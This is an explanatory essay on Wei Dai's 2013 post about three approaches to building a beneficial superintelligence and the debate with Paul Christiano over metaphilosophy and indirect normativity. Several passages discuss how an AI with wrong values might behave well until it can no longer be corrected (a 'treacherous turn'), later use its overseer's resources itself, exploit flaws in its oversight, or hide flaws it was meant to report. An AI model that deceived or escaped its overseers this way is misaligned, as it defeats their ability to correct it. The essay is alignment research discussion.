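# Wei Dai's "Three Approaches to 'Friendliness'" and the idea of metaphilosophical AI

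## What problem does the post pose, and what are the three approaches?

*Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* is a short essay that Wei Dai posted in July 2013 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the future of artificial intelligence. Dai argues that anyone who wants an AI to shape the whole future will need right answers to most open questions in philosophy, and he describes three ways to supply them. Much of the long comment thread is an exchange between Dai and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and people were still arguing over the same questions in 2026.

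Dai worked in cryptography early in his career. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he describes moving from the philosophy of science to probability theory, then to decision theory and, at about thirty-five, to metaphilosophy. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and whether and how philosophical reasoning reaches right answers.

### MIRI's plan in 2013

Dai was objecting to a plan by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had just changed its name from the Singularity Institute. It had until recently divided its effort between research, rationality training and a conference, the Singularity Summit. In an April strategy note, MIRI (2013) announced that it now did only research. It had sold the Summit and, according to its *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), put most of the money into a special fund for researchers working on "Friendly AI", its name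 for a very powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity.

Dai wrote of MIRI's "plan to build an FAI directly", but one commenter could not see where MIRI had said so. According to MIRI, its staff met three outsiders to discuss strategy on 27 October 2013, three months after the post. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, is the best evidence of whether MIRI meant to build an FAI itself. In it, the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says that civilization doesn't seem to be handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". He adds that the work need not happen in MIRI's basement, and that another project would do if it had cared about safety from the ground up and far more than any AI project then did. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell still had to ask whether MIRI should mainly be building its own Friendly AI or publishing results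 for others to use. So Dai was right about the aim, but who would carry it out was less settled than his phrase implies.

Yudkowsky also expected about 10 percent of the work to go into the "meta-utility function", the rule from which the AI would work out what to value, and 90 percent into building the rest of the AI so that the rule keeps working while the AI improves itself. Much of Dai's worry concerns the meta-utility function.

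### Friendly AI and AI safety

Dai thinks we can largely know which problems a future AI would raise, and that the ones we can foresee look superhumanly difficult. Other critics of MIRI had complained that nobody could yet know which problems would arise. Dai suspects that he and these critics have different tasks in mind.

Dai uses "AI safety" to mean making sure that a particular AI doesn't cause a disaster. How to do that depends on the machine, so someone who doesn't know what future AI will look like can't say much in advance. He uses "Friendly AI" for the question of which AI to build to get the best achievable future. (He puts "Friendliness" in quotation marks in his title because he thinks "optimality" comes closer.) Here the requirements follow from the goal. A machine that will decide what to do with everything has to know what is worth doing, whatever its hardware or learning algorithm,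 and anyone can already list the branches of philosophy that bear on that. Dai offers this only as a guess about where the disagreement comes from.

A commenter thought the distinction between safety and optimality mattered little, because optimality would be easy to add once we had a safe AI. Dai asked how we would get from a safely contained "Oracle AI" that helps people with technical problems to the best future before somebody else used the same technology unsafely. The commenter granted the point for contained systems, but explained that safety and optimality had seemed practically the same for an AI acting freely in the world. The two tasks do seem clearly distinct for tools that people keep under control, and less so for an AI that acts on its own.

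### From one AI to most of philosophy

Dai considers an AI that is going to take over the universe and arrange it as well as possible. He argues that it would need a full solution to moral philosophy, because it would have to know which "configurations of particles/fields", or perhaps which processes, are most valuable.

Moral philosophy in turn depends on other fields. If conscious experience is part of what matters, for instance, the AI has to know which physical systems are conscious, which is a question in the philosophy of mind. Dai adds metaphysics and aesthetics. The AI must also choose well given its values, so it needs decision theory (what makes a choice rational), epistemology (what makes a belief justified) and the philosophy of mathematics. Together these fields cover all the major areas of philosophy.

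Dai had worked on some of these problems himself. In 2023, he wrote that he and others had made some progress on decision theory and on the probability puzzles that arise when observers can be copied or lose their memories. He thought nobody had fully solved either.

The last step is that people can later drop a wrong theory of value, but an AI with permanent control that starts from one might go on making "wrong or suboptimal decisions for eternity".

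Dai's argument depends mostly on this step. If people could still correct the AI after a century, a philosophical error would do a century of harm, but the builders would need only a decent starting point and a way to improve on it. Dai's case is therefore about a singleton, a single decision-maker with lasting control over the world. Someone who doubts that anybody has to build a singleton soon can accept all the earlier steps without much alarm.

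### The three approaches

A builder who faces these open problems can, as far as Dai can see, deal with them in three ways.

- Normative AI: the builders settle every philosophical problem themselves beforehand and write the finished answers into the AI. They would have to anticipate every philosophical problem that the AI might meet between now and the end of the universe, on top of solving the ones philosophers have been stuck on for centuries.
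- Black-box metaphilosophical AI: the builders program the AI to use the minds of one or more human philosophers to help it solve philosophical problems, without themselves understanding what "doing philosophy" actually is. It is hard to test something that nobody understands, especially if it needs superhuman power before its philosophy starts to work.
- White-box metaphilosophical AI: the builders work out what philosophy is, precisely enough to write down an explicit algorithm for doing it, and the AI runs that algorithm. Dai thinks this may be the most promising approach, but he sees no visible progress on it and no clear hints about how to proceed.

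The terms "black-box" and "white-box" come from software testing, where a black-box test checks only a program's inputs and outputs, and a white-box test examines its code.

Such an AI might have to decide whether a thousand identical copies of a happy person are worth a thousand times as much as one. A normative AI has the answer built in from the start. A black-box AI works out what certain human philosophers would conclude, perhaps by simulating them. A white-box AI reasons through the question using a method that its builders wrote down and can inspect.

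Dai notes that an actual design may mix the approaches. One commenter sketched a mixture in which a normative part only has to be reliable enough to prevent an initial disaster, after which a metaphilosophical part takes over. Another commenter doubted that the approaches were three separate categories, and saw a continuous scale of how well the builders understand the problem they are solving. Dai's argument doesn't seem to depend on sharp boundaries between the approaches.

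Dai also allows that the future might turn out well without special effort from the builders, for example if being philosophical is "a natural attractor for any superintelligence", a state such minds tend toward wherever they start. He doesn't argue against this, but he sees no way to be confident of it ahead of time.

Yudkowsky gave a reason for doubt in the October conversation. When an AI holds a false belief, its predictions fail, and the parts of the system that still work can detect the error. A wrong goal produces no comparable failure, so an AI that maximizes paperclips doesn't update toward maximizing something else. If that's right, a superintelligence might well correct its mistakes in parts of epistemology but never its values, which are the starting point of Dai's argument.

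### Astronomical waste

Dai defines the AI's goal as minimizing expected "astronomical waste", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the value lost while the universe's resources go unused. Several commenters objected to the term.

One commenter, who leaned toward negative utilitarianism, which puts reducing suffering before creating happiness, objected that astronomical waste is a very specific concept that arises from total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome has the most total well-being. A total utilitarian counts every good life that could have existed but didn't as a loss. Most people don't think that way, so they can ignore the argument if it depends on that theory.

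Dai answered that a negative utilitarian has the analogous task of preventing "astronomical suffering", and that an AI with this task must solve the same philosophical problems. It would have to know which systems can suffer, how to weigh one suffering against another, and how to act when it is unsure. He said he had used "astronomical waste" loosely, for any potentially large shortfall from the optimal outcome, and elsewhere in the thread he wished the broader concept had an established name.

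That answers the objection that only total utilitarians need to care, but it doesn't apply to people whose ethics gives little weight to outer space. The same commenter pressed this point, arguing that under ordinary morality we should probably fix our current problems and treat expansion into space as relevant only where it affects them. Dai replied that he deals with his own moral uncertainty by giving each moral "faction" in himself a share of his resources and letting the factions trade, an approach inspired by Bostrom and Toby Ord. He described the post as the work of the faction that believes in unbounded utility (roughly, value that can keep growing without limit), written for the same faction in other people. He was "far from certain" that this faction represented correct morality or even his actual values.

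Another commenter would have been satisfied with an AI that makes people on Earth better off and leaves the rest of the universe for later. Somebody asked how such an AI would prevent, among other things, "private hell simulations". The reply was that humans would be the ones running them, so the AI needs power over people but not over the rest of the universe. This seems correct about control, but the AI would still have to distinguish a hell simulation from a harmless program, which requires a theory of which programs can suffer. Limiting the AI to Earth therefore shortens Dai's list of problems but leaves some of the hardest ones on it.

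### Making people smarter first

Dai concluded that humans probably can't solve these problems correctly with high confidence until they become significantly smarter. He knew that Yudkowsky disagreed, and thought this was because Yudkowsky believed the problems "just aren't that hard, relative to his abilities".

Dai makes the case for enhancement mostly in the comment thread. He mentions human cloning and embryo selection, and argues that both consist of basic science and engineering problems, which humans are generally good at. Many teams can work on them in parallel, and more money brings more progress. People can also learn by trial and error, because failing to get everything right on the first try wouldn't bring existential disaster. He adds that anyone who builds a Friendly AI has to build a general AI along the way, and that nobody has shown enhancement to be harder than even that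 part of the job. He thinks one government, or perhaps a large corporation or charity, would be enough if it took the problem seriously. He then criticizes MIRI on the grounds that research on Friendly AI brings powerful AI closer and so leaves less time for making people smarter.

In the main reply, one commenter argued that the difficulty is "still largely due to the security problem". Without catastrophic risks such as a badly built AI or a gradual drift in human values, humanity could take as long as it needed, or make people smarter first. Because these risks exist, it may not get the chance. Dai said that nobody had made the case that it was already too late. The commenter agreed that making people smarter was a potentially workable goal, but expected it to be much harder to do than to argue for.

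Another commenter was more hopeful, listing genetic screening, brain-computer interfaces, brain stimulation and drugs as routes, at least one of which would probably succeed before general AI arrived, but was unsure whether the boost would be large enough to help. Dai had once suggested a related idea, waiting for whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to think as that person would. But he had already found it "fairly convincing" that cruder brain-inspired AI would probably arrive first.

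The dates so far support the commenter who worried about time. A child whose parents had used embryo selection in the month of the post would be about twelve at the end of 2026. Enhancement of that kind can come first only if something holds AI back for decades, a condition Dai left mostly unstated in 2013 but now states. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he calls philosophical difficulty "an additional reason to pause/stop AI". The pause he has in mind may last several decades. One reason he wants a long pause is that enhanced people would grow up during it, and each cohort would speed up the work as it matured. When another forum user described Dai's first choice as an AI pause plus human intelligence enhancement, Dai answered the user's next question without disputing the description.

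MIRI's leaders have come to a view close to Dai's alternative from 2013. According to a footnote quoted in a comment under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares both think humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They would rather have a worldwide agreement keep powerful AI from being built until humanity can produce smarter people to work it out. The footnote is about alignment in general, though, and doesn't mention philosophy.

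## Could people solve philosophy first, or write down how it is done?

Two of Dai's approaches require the builders to do the hard philosophy themselves. They have to solve all of it for a normative AI, but only metaphilosophy for a white-box one.

### Writing in the answers

The obvious problem with normative AI is that philosophers work slowly. Dai restated the three approaches in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), and in the comments he said it was fairly likely that humanity would need at least another hundred years. Agreement among philosophers also wouldn't prove that they had finished. A reader of another of his posts recalled that philosophers had treated knowledge as justified true belief for 2,300 years, until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples. (Someone who happens to read the right time off a stopped clock has a justified true belief but hardly knows the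 time.) An AI built in 1960 on the standard theory of knowledge would have included that mistake.

The builders also have to anticipate every problem. Dai named two that we can already foresee, one raised by agents that can be copied and the other by an AI that radically changes its picture of the world, but he didn't explain either in detail.

Copying causes problems for ordinary ideas about probability. Suppose an AI holds a lottery ticket with a one in a thousand chance of winning, and arranges for a million copies of itself to wake up if it wins and only one if it loses. If it counts every copy it might be, weighting each by the chance of that outcome, it should be 99.9 percent confident of waking up as a winner. The odds of the lottery haven't changed, so this seems wrong, but it isn't obvious what should replace the counting rule. An AI that can copy itself easily would face such choices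 all the time.

An AI's goal can turn out to refer to nothing as the AI learns more about the world. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, then found that phlogiston doesn't exist. An AI built in 1750 to keep as much phlogiston as possible in the world's wood would have faced this problem when it learned about oxygen. It could translate its goal into "stop wood from burning" or "preserve the chemical energy in wood", but these call for different actions (only the second gives it a reason to stop rot), and the original goal doesn't favor either. The same could happen to a goal about persons or pain if later science describes minds in quite different terms. So a normative AI needs a rule for translating its values into concepts that nobody has thought of yet.

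Dai then asked what else we might be missing. Nobody can check that such a list is complete. I think this makes foresight the worse of his two difficulties, because more time for philosophy wouldn't remove it.

Paul Christiano thought normative AI was "by far the worst" of the three approaches. Dai had argued in the comments to *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* that, given enough time, people could become more confident in a normative or white-box AI than in a black-box one. Christiano replied that a normative AI has to work correctly across a range of conditions nobody anticipated, and that a mistake in its values generally leads to a "treacherous turn". An AI with the wrong values has a reason to behave well while people can still correct it, and to stop once they can't. Tests on an early, weak version would therefore look fine whether or not its values were right. He placed white-box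 AI between the other two, and wanted something as close to a human as possible to stay in control for as long as possible.

Dai asked how sure we could be of an AI built on the right answers, while Christiano asked what happens if the answers are wrong. Builders wouldn't know whether their answers were right, so Christiano's question seems more useful for deciding what to build.

### Why white-box AI might be the best bet

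Dai's first reason for hope is that few people have tried to solve metaphilosophy, so we have no strong evidence that it is superhumanly difficult.

He gave a better reason in the comment thread. Builders could run a white-box AI on very little computing power, read the philosophy it produced, fix the bugs and then give it slightly more power, expecting its philosophy to improve as the power increased. The AI would be too weak to outsmart them throughout this process.

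Christiano asked why anyone had to write the algorithm down. He argued that if people understood philosophy well enough to program a weak philosopher, teaching the same thing to an AI that learns should be no harder. Dai answered that without an explicit algorithm, we couldn't tell whether the AI had learned philosophy or "some subtly wrong version" of it. If builders had the algorithm and looked inside the learner for it, he would call that approach white-box too.

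But the gradual test has a weakness, because somebody has to judge whether the AI's philosophy is getting better. Ten years later, in the comments to *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai wrote that humans "often can't recognize good philosophy", and gave Newcomb's problem as an example. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take an open box holding a thousand dollars. People who take only the closed box end up richer, but people who take both point out that the money is already there or it isn't. Dai thinks taking both is a mistake, and by his account about half of philosophers would do it. Whichever answer is right, about half of philosophers would mark it wrong if a white-box AI gave it.

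For this reason Dai wants a theory of how philosophical reasoning ought to work, which may differ from how people do it. He hopes the right theory would look correct to many people, who would then trust an AI that followed it.

He has never been very optimistic about finding one. In 2019 he said the work had a small chance of a large benefit. He thought somebody should attack the problem, if only to produce evidence that it is hard. Without such evidence, he didn't know how to persuade people to accept sacrifices such as stopping technological progress, though he didn't expect the evidence to be very persuasive.

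### What success would look like

Dai would count metaphilosophy as solved when we understand philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematics or science, and ideally better. Logicians have stated the rules of inference in mathematics exactly enough for a computer to check a proof line by line. For science there is Solomonoff induction, a formula for ideal prediction. Its predictions combine those of every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, with a program's weight halved for each extra bit of length. No real computer can fully compute it, but it is at least a definite proposal. A commenter under *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) called both formalizations "very far from perfect" and saw nothing even remotely like them for philosophy.

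The post also presents the opposing view of the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who thinks philosophy is a science that differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and that thousands of researchers advance it in small steps. The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right, but isn't confident. Even if Williamson is right, it's not clear that this would help someone building a white-box AI. The builder needs philosophy written down as an algorithm, and organic chemists can do good work without ever writing down organic chemistry that way.

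### What is philosophy?

Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) is his main attempt to say what such an algorithm would have to do. He offers several overlapping accounts of philosophy. The first is that philosophy is what we do with confusing questions, the ones for which we have no other established method. This describes when people are doing philosophy but not how they do it. One commenter in 2023 suspected that there may be no single method to find. On this view, philosophy consists of whatever subjects lack agreed criteria of success, and a subject leaves philosophy once people agree on some, so the subjects that remain might have little in common.

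Dai also connects philosophy with handling unfamiliar cases. A machine-learning system given an input unlike its training data tends to extrapolate more or less at random, while a person can notice that something is wrong and feel confused. People have this reaction when they ask whether insects matter morally, or whether torturing one person is worse than giving a vast number of people a speck of dust in the eye. Dai thinks philosophical reasoning then sometimes lets them generalize correctly.

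This account comes closest to something one could program. A commenter suggested modeling an agent as confused when new evidence makes its beliefs more spread out. After a thousand heads in a row, the agent is nearly sure that a coin always lands heads. A single tail refutes that, so the agent has to spread its belief over many slightly different biases and explore again. But this agent had every possible bias on its list from the start. In philosophy, the right answer is often one nobody has listed, and noticing confusion doesn't produce it.

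Dai elsewhere describes philosophy as a general way of solving problems that may work on anything but is painfully slow, so it makes sense to use it to find faster methods. Philosophers mostly stopped trying to answer individual scientific questions and worked on scientific method instead, and they did something similar with logic and decision theory. Metaphilosophy would apply the same approach to philosophy itself.

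Several readers doubted that this makes the problem easier. One said we would be skeptical of somebody who couldn't understand mathematics and proposed to work on metamathematics instead. Another said that programming a robot to walk is much harder than walking. Dai replied that humans can already do philosophy, just very slowly, so the walking analogy doesn't tell us how much more philosophy we have to solve first. He added that a general class of problems can be easier to understand than one of its members. For example, someone with a good theory of decisions might program an AI to solve a complicated decision problem without understanding that problem.

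The reader who brought up the robot did see one hopeful route, in which philosophers make a lot of progress on particular problems, notice that a few "generators" produce many of the solutions, and find reasons to expect the same generators to work on new problems. Dai thought their positions were close, though he gave other routes a bit more weight. If that route is the right one, white-box AI isn't much of a shortcut, because people would first have to do a good part of the work needed for a normative AI.

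Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, tries to formalize one such generator, the ability to find new concepts that divide a subject into parts we can study separately. Take a collection of detailed facts L, for example everything about each of a thousand trees, and look for a summary H, such as what trees are like in general, for which

P(Lᵢ | H, all the other L) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H).

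In words, once you know the summary, learning about the other trees tells you almost nothing more about this one. Ruthenis says philosophical reasoning is finding H, and most other thinking is applying an H that somebody has already found. This is much more definite than anything in Dai's post, but it leaves open how to choose L, and the search remains "babble-and-prune" trial and error with some unknown shortcuts. The account also suits chemistry better than ethics. Two moral theories can agree about every observable fact and still disagree about what to do, so we can't choose between them by testing how well they summarize the facts.

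Dai's last main account describes philosophy as a debate with no fixed end. In mathematics, a proof can settle a dispute, perhaps after a couple more rounds of finding and fixing flaws, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid step. Philosophers have no such agreement, so any step may meet a new objection, which may itself fail. Dai compares philosophy to a machine that may revise its answer at any time and never signals that it is done. A program for philosophy would need a rule for when to stop and act, and Dai's account doesn't include one.

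None of these accounts is close to an algorithm. Most describe what philosophy achieves or what it looks like from outside, but a programmer would also need to know how one thought should lead to the next.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

One of the 2013 commenters doubted that such an algorithm was possible, and used a problem from Derek Parfit to explain why. Suppose one world has 10 billion people who each have a welfare of 80, a very good life, and another has 1 trillion people who each have a welfare of 1, a life barely worth living. Total welfare is 800 billion in the first world and 1,000 billion in the second, so a rule that ranks worlds by total welfare would rank the second higher. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and philosophers have been trying to avoid it ever since.

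Comparing average welfare doesn't easily solve the problem. It ranks the first world higher, with an average of 80 against 1, but it also ranks a world with a single person at 90 above the one with 10 billion people at 80.

The commenter observed that the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't break any rule of inference. We reject it because we look at the second world and think "my morality says that that is wrong". We could program that reaction into an AI only if we already understood our values thoroughly, but the AI was supposed to work those out for us. The commenter thought the same was true in other areas of philosophy, since decision theorists start from a sense of what winning means and epistemologists start from the kind of truth they care about. White-box AI would then reduce to a mixture of normative AI and black-box AI.

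In support, the commenter cited a theorem of Satosi Watanabe's about classification. Two swans and a duckling can form eight groups, counting the empty one, and any two of the birds appear together in exactly two of them. So if we only count shared groups, the swans have no more in common with each other than with the duckling. To put the swans together, we have to decide that some properties matter more than others, and logic doesn't determine which.

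In Parfit's example, a program can do the sums without any human values, and it can prove that the adding-up rule conflicts with the judgment that the second world is worse. It can't work out from the sums which of the two to give up, so the commenter is right that some input has to come from humans. But a method can take human judgments as data without containing them, just as Solomonoff induction contains no observations. A white-box AI could ask people about the two worlds, then follow explicit rules for weighing their reactions against the simplicity of a principle. Another commenter in the same thread expected roughly this kind of white-box method, one that consults human brains on questions such as what is good.

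The objection still applies to the weighing rules. One philosopher accepts the second world because the adding-up rule is so simple, and another drops the rule because the result is so bad. If they differ only in their values, the builders have to choose between them when they write the algorithm, and at that point they are building a normative AI. White-box AI may well contain a few normative answers that the builders can't avoid, though this doesn't make it entirely normative.

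### What if there is no correct method?

In 2023, a commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* took this worry further, suggesting that perhaps there is no correct metaphilosophy, just as there are no "right preferences", and people do philosophy as their starting assumptions and surroundings have led them to. Dai called this "definitely a possibility" he had considered himself, and wished more people would study it.

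Another reader argued that the lack of a correct method would be a reason to work on metaphilosophy. A smarter AI might find a correct method for us if one exists. Otherwise, the method it uses will depend on how people happened to build it, so we would have to decide which ways of reasoning we endorse before we hand it our questions. The commenter who had raised the objection found this "not an unreasonable position", but thought the practical priority was to buy time.

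The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it means that builders could no longer aim to understand philosophy as well as we understand mathematics, because there would be no fact for them to get right. They would instead be choosing a method for everyone, and people who disagree about philosophy will probably disagree about that choice too.

Dai reports little progress on either task. He wrote in 2023 that he wasn't sure how hard metaphilosophy really is, "but I'm not making much progress on it by myself". That is only weak evidence that the problem is too hard, since he also found virtually nobody else interested in it. He described the views of four unnamed people he knew. One was confident that the first advanced AI, if aligned, would quickly make it possible to upload human minds and would then leave the philosophical questions to the uploads. Another had an unpublished idea for making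 AI philosophically competent but was too busy to write it up. A third kept metaphilosophy in the back of their mind while working on other things, and the fourth thought it important and neglected but was better suited to a different part of AI alignment.

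## Could an AI leave the hard questions to human judgment?

If builders can neither settle the philosophical questions nor write down how to do philosophy, the remaining approach in Dai's *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* is to use human philosophers as a black box. Dai's example is Paul Christiano's version of indirect normativity, which gives an AI a procedure for finding the right values instead of a list of them.

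### A goal that nobody has worked out

Christiano's procedure has three steps.

1. Record what a person sees and hears and how the person responds. The simplest program that fits the record then serves as a mathematical definition of that person.
2. Describe an imaginary place where the simulated person can think in safety, with an extremely powerful computer and as much time as they want.
3. Tell the AI to pursue whatever goal the person would eventually settle on.

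The AI can be switched on before anyone runs the simulation, because the description already defines its goal, much as "the largest prime number below 10 to the power of a billion" defines a number that nobody has calculated. If the AI needs to know how much a thousand copies of a happy person are worth, the right answer is whatever the simulated person would say after perhaps several thousand years of thought.

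Christiano (2012) claimed in *A formalization of indirect normativity* that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to something terrible if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

If minds are fragile, a slightly wrong simulation of a person might be useless. In a comment on *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano said he thinks fragility also makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model soon makes predictions that don't match the record and can be ruled out. This works for situations like the recorded ones, but a model could fit years of ordinary life and still go wrong after a thousand years alone with a giant computer. A real person could go wrong there too, and Christiano later worried that people in such strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions.

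Dai had two objections. The AI needs enormous computing power to find out what the simulated person would decide, and Dai expected that it would have to be superhumanly capable to get it, so nobody could safely test whether the procedure gives sane answers. He also didn't see why the AI, already very powerful, wouldn't cause a disaster before it had worked out which goals it was supposed to pursue.

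A commenter replied that an AI can protect the definition of its goal without knowing what the goal is, and has good reason to, because it needs the definition to achieve the goal. But this doesn't protect everything else, and the commenter expected that such an AI would "probably use the Earth itself for something else". The suggested remedy was to mention the Earth's recent state in the definition, so that the AI would have a reason to record that state before using the Earth. The record might let the AI work out later what people had wanted, but it wouldn't keep those people alive.

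Christiano hoped that the AI could do better by reasoning about the simulated person from the start. We can guess that such a person wouldn't want everybody dead, so an AI as smart as us should be able to guess it too. He later conceded that an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. And even if it gets all the easy guesses right, we would learn little from that about its answers to the hard questions, which are the reason for building it this way.

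### Emulating the philosophers first

The commenter also proposed a version in which humans develop whole brain emulation themselves. The builders would emulate a team of researchers, test the emulations as they would any new technology, and write the team into the AI's goal. The AI would only have to run the program and act on the result, and the builders could test whether it does this by giving it simpler programs they fully understand. The emulated team would have plenty of time for philosophy because the AI would deal with outside threats.

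This answers much of Dai's objection about testing, because people do the philosophy. But a one-year test can't show what the team will believe after ten thousand years, and the commenter agreed that the team's values might drift. The builders also have to get decision theory right before they start, because the AI uses it to pursue any goal. The commenter thought mistakes in decision theory would be harder to notice. Christiano, though, wrote in *Indirect decision theory* that he was "certainly not yet convinced" that people couldn't leave that subject to an AI too.

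Dai still expected cruder brain-inspired AI to arrive before the emulations. The commenter accepted that waiting was risky but saw no realistic plan that avoided emulation, even with somewhat smarter humans. Dai seems to have been right about the order, since language models are now far ahead of any emulation of a human brain.

Someone else suggested building several black-box AIs and trusting the answers on which they agree. If three designs each get a question wrong one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only one time in a thousand. But their errors wouldn't be independent if they all learned from human philosophers. Three such AIs built in 1960 would probably have agreed that knowledge is justified true belief, a definition most philosophers now reject.

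### Working for a cleverer alien

Christiano later defended simpler designs in the same thread, apparently in about 2015, in which the AI tries to satisfy a human overseer whose considered judgments it learns to predict. One version answers questions, and the other uses reinforcement learning to learn to act in whatever way earns high scores from the overseer.

Dai thought these designs also needed superhuman ability. A human in the AI's place could ask "what would I think if I were the overseer?" and rely on having a similar mind. An AI with no philosophical ability of its own would have to model the overseer from scratch, including the overseer's philosophical reasoning.

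Christiano asked Dai to imagine being an AI that wants high scores from its overseer, a superintelligent alien whose values and philosophy are very different from Dai's. Dai wouldn't need to understand alien ethics to do well. He could acquire resources, avoid anything the alien would find terrible, and make sure that the alien stayed safe and in control of those resources. Christiano thought even a fairly weak AI could find and follow this strategy.

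Dai agreed that he would probably behave like this while he was no smarter than the alien. But suppose the alien came to trust him and made him smarter than itself. His model of the alien would keep improving until he decided that he could serve its values more efficiently by using the resources himself. If the model were wrong on some fine point, the result could be a disaster for the alien, which could not have predicted it from his earlier behavior. He might also find a flaw in the system and exploit it.

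Christiano replied to the worry about a wrong model by saying that the AI could ask the alien. Asking takes very little effort compared with most plans that might destroy the alien's world, and an AI that expects low scores for catastrophes has a reason to be careful. It would act recklessly only if something else had gone wrong, for example if the aliens couldn't recognize a catastrophe when they evaluated the plan.

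Christiano responded to the worry about flaws by arguing that an AI would usually be able to see a flaw before it could exploit it. He thought a slightly weaker version, or one with less time or less influence on the world, could usually spot the flaw and tell the overseer. For example, if a malicious answer could take over the computer that displays it, the builders could first have a similarly smart AI examine each answer and let it output only "possible exploit" or "not a possible exploit". Christiano couldn't think of a flaw that nobody could notice before it became exploitable, but he admitted that this was "not such great reassurance".

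The argument requires the weaker AI to be honest. If it is already waiting for a chance to turn on its overseer, it has no reason to report the flaw. Christiano recognized this, and expected such a treacherous turn from the question-answering design, which he agreed was hard to test. He saw no reason to expect one from the reinforcement learning design, but he didn't prove that it wouldn't happen, and said that his theoretical argument wasn't especially strong.

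Dai didn't prove his side either. He said he had no specific reason in mind, but expected that failures involving large amounts of computing power could quite easily be catastrophic. Christiano, who thought normative AI was worse, asked why this should count more against black-box designs than against the others. Dai's skepticism seems to apply to any very powerful AI, so it is a better argument for not building one than for choosing between designs.

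They also disagreed about how much philosophy the alien's helper would need. Dai pointed out that acquiring resources raises many ethical questions. A new invention may increase the risk of human extinction, a trade may enrich one group at another's expense, and somebody has to decide how much animal suffering matters. The AI can ask the overseer, but the overseer probably doesn't know either. Christiano thought that if somebody were pursuing his values with the policies available today, answering a dozen or so questions would be enough to get much more than 99 percent of the potential value. Even a billion questions wouldn't be a big deal, he thought, though answering them would be a significant occupation for humans.

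Christiano's estimate is about today's choices, but Dai wanted an AI that could eventually answer the hard questions correctly by itself. Builders who watched it consult people would learn very little about whether it could do that.

### What would caution cost?

A safe AI may not help much if people with careless AIs outcompete everyone else. Dai compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by being reckless whatever the other does, but both do better if neither is reckless than if both are. Christiano thought the reckless approach was "maybe" 1 percent cheaper, and probably less.

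He gave an example of how the difference could stay so small. Suppose the AI designs an improvement to itself, and explaining to the overseer why it's safe takes 100 times as much work as designing it. If the overseer demands an explanation for only one improvement in 10,000, the explanations add an average of 100/10,000, or 1 percent, to the work.

As long as the AI can't tell which improvements the overseer will check, rare checks could make it careful about all of them. But Christiano acknowledged that this works only if the AI can predict what the overseer would approve of. If it can't, and the overseer checks one improvement in 10,000, then 9,999 of every 10,000 mistakes get through, and a single mistake might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

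Christiano then argued that people could simply wait out a 1 percent difference. Suppose careless projects start with 10 percent of the world's economy and grow 1 percent faster than the rest. When the careful part has grown 1,000-fold, the careless part has grown by a factor of 1,000^1.01, or about 1,072. Its share is then

(0.1 × 1,072) / (0.1 × 1,072 + 0.9 × 1,000) ≈ 10.6%.

Christiano rounded this to 11 percent. He compared the growth involved to everything that happened between the year 0 and 2015, and thought the AI situation would surely change over that much economic growth.

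The conclusion depends heavily on the size of the advantage. The same calculation gives the careless part 18 percent of the economy if it grows 10 percent faster, and 78 percent if it grows 50 percent faster. So most of the dispute was about whether 1 percent was realistic.

Dai said it "seems really low to me". Even when nobody demands an explanation, the AI has to predict how the overseer would judge its plan, which includes predicting what other AIs would say for and against it. Christiano answered that the AI could usually just act, and think about how to defend the action only if somebody asked.

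Dai's other reasons were more philosophical. An overseer who isn't sure whether negative feedback harms AIs trained by reinforcement learning may have to avoid building many of them, even if they are the most efficient kind. Stopping to ask about everyday ethical questions also takes time. Both problems are worse for people whose ethical views are complicated or uncertain, so the most thoughtful people would be at the greatest disadvantage. Christiano replied that if the most efficient action really is unethical, no method of controlling AI can remove the disadvantage of refusing to take it. That's true, but people who refuse would still fall behind.

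Dai also expected small advantages to matter a great deal, because few people would hire an AI that is 99 percent as efficient as the best one when anyone can copy the best. Christiano had already raised a similar problem. Without it, he said, waiting would be almost completely satisfactory even with a gap of 5 percent. He added that a project can turn a small advantage into large profits only by trading a lot with the rest of the world, which makes it easier to regulate. Governments could tax careless projects, audit them or require a minimum of human involvement. Dai doubted that outsiders could tell which projects were skimping on safety, and thought people might copy a safe AI, remove the oversight and make themselves the overseer.

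Neither of them had measured any of these disadvantages. Christiano described his ideas about regulation as unusually wild speculation, and said the issue was too complicated for vague theorizing to be accurate. His case for patience is convincing if the figure is 1 percent but not if it is 50 percent, and the exchange doesn't establish which is closer to the truth.

### Does anyone have to build a singleton now?

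Christiano also doubted that Dai's three approaches covered all the options. He thought the list might make sense for a singleton, which society might well build eventually. But he had seen no strong argument that people would have to design one with anything like their present knowledge. The best argument he knew was that AI might go from roughly human level to dominating the world very quickly. He gave that less than a 10 percent chance and expected the transition to take at least years, during which people could experiment. Even after a fast transition, he thought, AIs under human control might help people move to a society better prepared for the problem.

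Dai thought it was "a terrible idea" to have humans control superintelligent AIs, because humans aren't wise enough, and said he wouldn't trust himself with one. He also thought the opportunity to build a singleton might not last. If many people had powerful AIs that obeyed them, they might be unable or unwilling to combine those AIs later, and might race each other to spread through space and use up its resources. An obedient AI also wouldn't give Dai more time to think than he already had, because other people would use theirs to develop dangerous technology and he would have to do the same to keep up.

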